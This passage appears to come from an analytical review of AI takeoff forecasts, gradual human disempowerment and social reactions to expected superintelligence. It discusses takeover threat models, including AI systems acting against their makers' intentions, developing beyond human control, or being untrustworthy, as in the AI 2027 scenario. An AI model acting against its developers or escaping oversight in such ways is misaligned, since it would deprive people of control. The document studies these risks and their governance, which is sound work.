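Gradual disempowerment fits social shaping theory much better than a sudden takeover does. A sudden takeover depends on a machine that pursues its own aims and defeats everyone who tries to stop it, and social shaping theorists can say little about whether that could happen. Gradual disempowerment consists of decisions by managers, ministers and customers, and each decision could have gone otherwise. The theory's existing ideas explain why these decisions would be hard to reverse. A ministry that had replaced its staff would have contracts, software and budgets built around AI, which is technological momentum. It would also have lost its former staff's tacit knowledge, much as the United States lost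 the ability to make Fogbank. Rivalry would make reversal harder still, as Dafoe's thesis implies, because a company whose managers insisted on making every decision themselves could lose customers to one that let AI decide in seconds.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that the process would run to its end. If AI systems do what their users ask, people could ask them how to keep their influence. People might also keep their income by owning shares in AI companies. Jedlička objects that people would resist disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI which faithfully serves each user does not solve a coordination problem, because every company could use an obedient system to compete harder. Ownership protects people only while courts and governments enforce it, and many people own almost nothing.

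Mueller's point about money, electricity and physical means is a good reason to think that an AI system could not seize power overnight. It is a weak objection to gradual disempowerment, in which people provide these things themselves, year after year, because each new system is useful. Gradual disempowerment also does not require step 4 of the takeoff argument, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions. It could happen at today's pace of progress or a slower one, and a fast takeoff would mainly leave people less time to notice it. Evidence against a fast takeoff is therefore not evidence against gradual disempowerment.

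People can delegate work to AI without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost all realistic means of restoring their influence. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis but pays to train doctors to work without it can still return to human diagnosis. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people retain, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. Employment surveys from late 2026 suggest that the loss of influence has not gone far. Most American employees still did not use AI at work every day, and governments still depended on taxes from people with jobs.

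## Surveys, forecasts and the effects of expecting a takeoff

Companies, investors and governments are already acting on what they expect AI to become. Whether or not they are right, their expectations can change the outcome, because people who expect a takeoff may fund it, race towards it or try to stop it.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would speed up every other risk, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is step 3 of the takeoff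 argument. Yet 16 also gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so many of the researchers were evidently worried about something they did not consider certain.

We should not conclude that 80 per cent of AI researchers think this way, because most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, and they found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Participants' reasons are more informative than the counts. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics saw more obstacles. Company researchers said academics had not watched the progress from inside, and sceptics replied that companies must impress investors. A PhD student said anyone who raised such scenarios at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

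Field and colleagues found that between half and about two-thirds of their interviewees, depending on the counting method, expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research mostly for internal use. Selling it would help a company's rivals and leave less computing power for its own research. Others thought companies needed the revenue too badly to hold such a system back.

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it, and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that effective computing power, which combines more computing with better algorithms, would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The AI specialists' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per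 cent. When METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were nearly equal, at 20.5 and 18 per cent respectively.

They still disagreed about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a single year, the specialists' median forecast was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent such events. The two groups imagined the same speed but expected different consequences, which is close to the disagreement between proponents of takeoff and defenders of institutions. But with only 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude, the study is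 better evidence of where people disagree than of who is right.

Part of the acceleration has since happened, although agents still lacked the ability that was supposed to signal it. In the summer of 2026, agents failed the shadow evaluations, which were open-ended research projects of this kind. Yet METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

### AI 2027 and its changing dates

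The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about how AI might develop from 2025 onwards, with dates and numbers that readers could check. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, which differ in whether the leading company slows down after signs that its AI cannot be trusted, so even this scenario depends on an institution's decision. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

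Members of the group have compared events with the scenario several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had scored lower than predicted on a major programming test, while OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the prediction. The group revised its forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

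| Date | Events compared with the scenario | What the group then expected |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65 per cent of the predicted pace | Takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030, if progress continued at that pace and growth in computing power and staff slowed |
| April 2026 | Coding had improved faster than the group expected | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
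| August 2026 | 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 per cent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI's effect on the speed of research five months ahead | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The group roughly defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, even if the company could hire the best in the world. When Kokotajlo shared the November forecast, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

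The group's August comparison combined many quantities, while its November comparison considered only how much AI was speeding up AI progress. The November forecast relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, which implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI still caused 80 per cent of the increase, its contribution could be between 1.24 and 2.6 times.

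So far, the scenario has been more accurate about technology and revenue than about society. According to Lifland and colleagues, it had the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently has not happened. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public cared about AI, although they doubt the survey they used was a good measure.

Since August the group has also limited its forecasts to what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Its November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The 2027 date is therefore not evidence that institutions will fail to respond, because the forecasters assumed there would be no response.

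### Who underestimated AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

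Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI found that the median participant in another survey had predicted a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, almost exactly the actual result. The median forecast was far too low on only one test, in cybersecurity. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now. Superforecasters were too cautious about what AI would be able to do, but so far they have been right to doubt that it would quickly transform the economy.

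Good forecasts over a year or two do not validate forecasts of a takeoff. Extending the current trend can produce good short-term forecasts, but a fast takeoff requires the trend to steepen once AI does most of the research. In the basic growth model, progress before that point looks the same whether the returns to research are 0.7 or 2. If someone gave a takeoff a 20 per cent chance, and recent progress was 1.2 times as likely with a takeoff coming as without one, they should raise their estimate only to about 23 per cent. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would justify a larger change.

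The many underestimates may also have a common cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Ten forecasts that went wrong for that reason are closer to one mistake than to ten independent ones. They are still a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that a takeoff is decades away.

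### Where the expectations come from

Researchers in STS study the expectations themselves. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), compare three texts, each representing a camp in the debate over AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible and regards regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on communities that AI already harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the path of technology as predetermined, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

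Oldenburg and Papyshev's own evidence only partly supports this conclusion, and one text is little evidence of what a whole camp believes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an international halt and an "off switch", which would make no sense if its staff thought the outcome inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev read the Distributed AI Research Institute as holding that people can reshape AI or refuse it.

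Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Many define AI by comparing it with people, and some assume that it will become conscious. Others calculate the probability of catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues think these calculations make speculation look objective and pressure readers to act. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics that any such AI would depend on.

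That last criticism is less true of recent work. Bareis and colleagues searched in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed publications, although they acknowledge that most of the debate is elsewhere. They therefore missed the growth models of 2025 and 2026, which explicitly include chips, spending and training time. Their point about politics still holds, since most of these models take political decisions as given.

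Neither study can show whether a fast takeoff will happen, because explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false. If sociologists explain true and false beliefs in the same way, as David Bloor proposed, a social explanation alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers at AI companies may expect a takeoff partly because their employers encourage such talk, and academics may doubt it partly because their colleagues reward doubt. Both are reasons to give less weight to either group's beliefs and more to measurements, but neither is evidence of how high the returns to research are.

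### Predictions that change the outcome

Sociologists call a description performative if it helps to bring about what it describes. Robert Merton's classic example is a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Donald MacKenzie found a subtler case in financial options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Economists published a formula for option prices in 1973. Market prices did not fit it well at first, but moved closer to it as traders began using it, then moved away again after the stock market crash of 1987. A prediction can also turn out wrong because people act to prevent what it predicts.

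The more an outcome consists of what people believe, the more a prediction can affect it. A sound bank can fail just because depositors lose confidence in it. Belief in a takeoff can bring AI companies money, chips and staff, but it cannot make software improve more for a given amount of research. Moore's law similarly guided the chip industry's efforts but did not guarantee their success. Expectations can therefore bring a takeoff forward, but they cannot produce one if the returns to research are too low.

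Expectations appear to be having this effect. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Earlier research cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev found that China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable in their national strategies. It also identified a lock-in effect, in which investments must earn returns and governments must keep their promises. Chan and colleagues also warn that a state might take or threaten pre-emptive action merely because it expects a rival's intelligence explosion to give that rival a decisive military lead.

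Even people who warn about AI can end up competing to build it. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the following year. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that same year he started another AI company, xAI.

It is much harder to show that forecasts caused the investment. Investors also respond to sales, which have exceeded many forecasts. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Investors with no interest in superintelligence might have paid for many of the same data centres.

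Warnings have also led to attempts at restraint. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised that warning, then helped draft California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. After METR published its study of Anthropic in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems might be able to take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

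If a warning like Christiano's led to a pause and no takeover followed, many people would conclude that he had been wrong. A fair test would require knowing what would have happened without the pause, which nobody could observe.

### Jedlička's social singularity

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that such reactions could matter more than the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe slowly. It concentrates on Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment and on a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, job losses and other harms build up until society collapses.

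He mainly objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Both scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse, but none in which people notice the danger and change course. He attributes this to a way of thinking that treats society as a set of interacting systems and neglects conflict and agency. He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic, even though they cover politics, culture and the economy.

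Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could redirect events:

- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe AI is doing. If the public blames AI for job losses, it may not matter politically whether AI caused them.
- **Mobilisation.** People who depend on the AI industry for their income might defend it as "AI-loyalists", while people who had lost work or autonomy might organise against it. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812.
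- **Path dependence.** Early choices, such as whether to release a model's weights, affect later systems and are hard to reverse.
- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI will probably spread at different speeds and meet different kinds of resistance.
- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people will become attached to AI companions. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and will push back, a response that psychologists call reactance.

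These mechanisms lead to his idea of a social singularity, a rupture in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI. It might happen before such AI exists, or even if it never does. The reaction would have to be powerful enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation alone would not count. It could stop or speed up AI progress, or it could fail and strengthen the companies it was aimed at.

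Jedlička is right that a scenario without organised opposition is incomplete. But opposition does not always succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had mostly short-lived effects; Britain sent soldiers against them, and the machines stayed. His concept of a social singularity is also hard to test, because if a reaction counts as one only when it redirects AI, we can recognise it only afterwards. He leaves it to later research to specify the conditions under which each mechanism would become decisive.

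### Whether a reaction could come in time

Jedlička allows that the reactions he describes may take years or decades. This is a minor problem for his criticism of gradual scenarios, which unfold just as slowly, but a serious one for anyone relying on such reactions in a fast takeoff. However, people can react to an expected takeoff before it starts. If a binding limit takes L months to introduce and the takeoff lasts T months, people must start at least L − T months before the takeoff to have the limit in place before it ends, and earlier still if the limit has to take effect before the most dangerous stage.

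California gives a rough idea of L. Legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the weaker law that followed its veto, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, about 23 months later. For a six-month takeoff, a similar effort would have to begin at least 17 months before the takeoff started. If it began with METR's study in November 2026, the law would take effect around October 2028. That would be too late if the AI 2027 group is right about 2027, but early enough if the group's February forecast was more accurate.

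Opinions change much faster than laws. The AI 2027 group published its new forecast five days after METR's study, and Christiano called for a pause within two weeks. Governments can also act quickly when they already have the necessary powers. In March 2020, once hospitals were filling with COVID-19 patients, many governments closed schools and borders within weeks. Early signs of a takeoff might be much harder to see, especially if companies kept their best systems for internal use, as many researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected.

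In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan and colleagues argue that governments should therefore prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence appears. Such a plan needs a trigger, and the interviewed researchers disagreed about whether anyone could define a good one. One pointed out that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. Another worried that a limit could be set too early and hold back useful research, or set too late to be useful.
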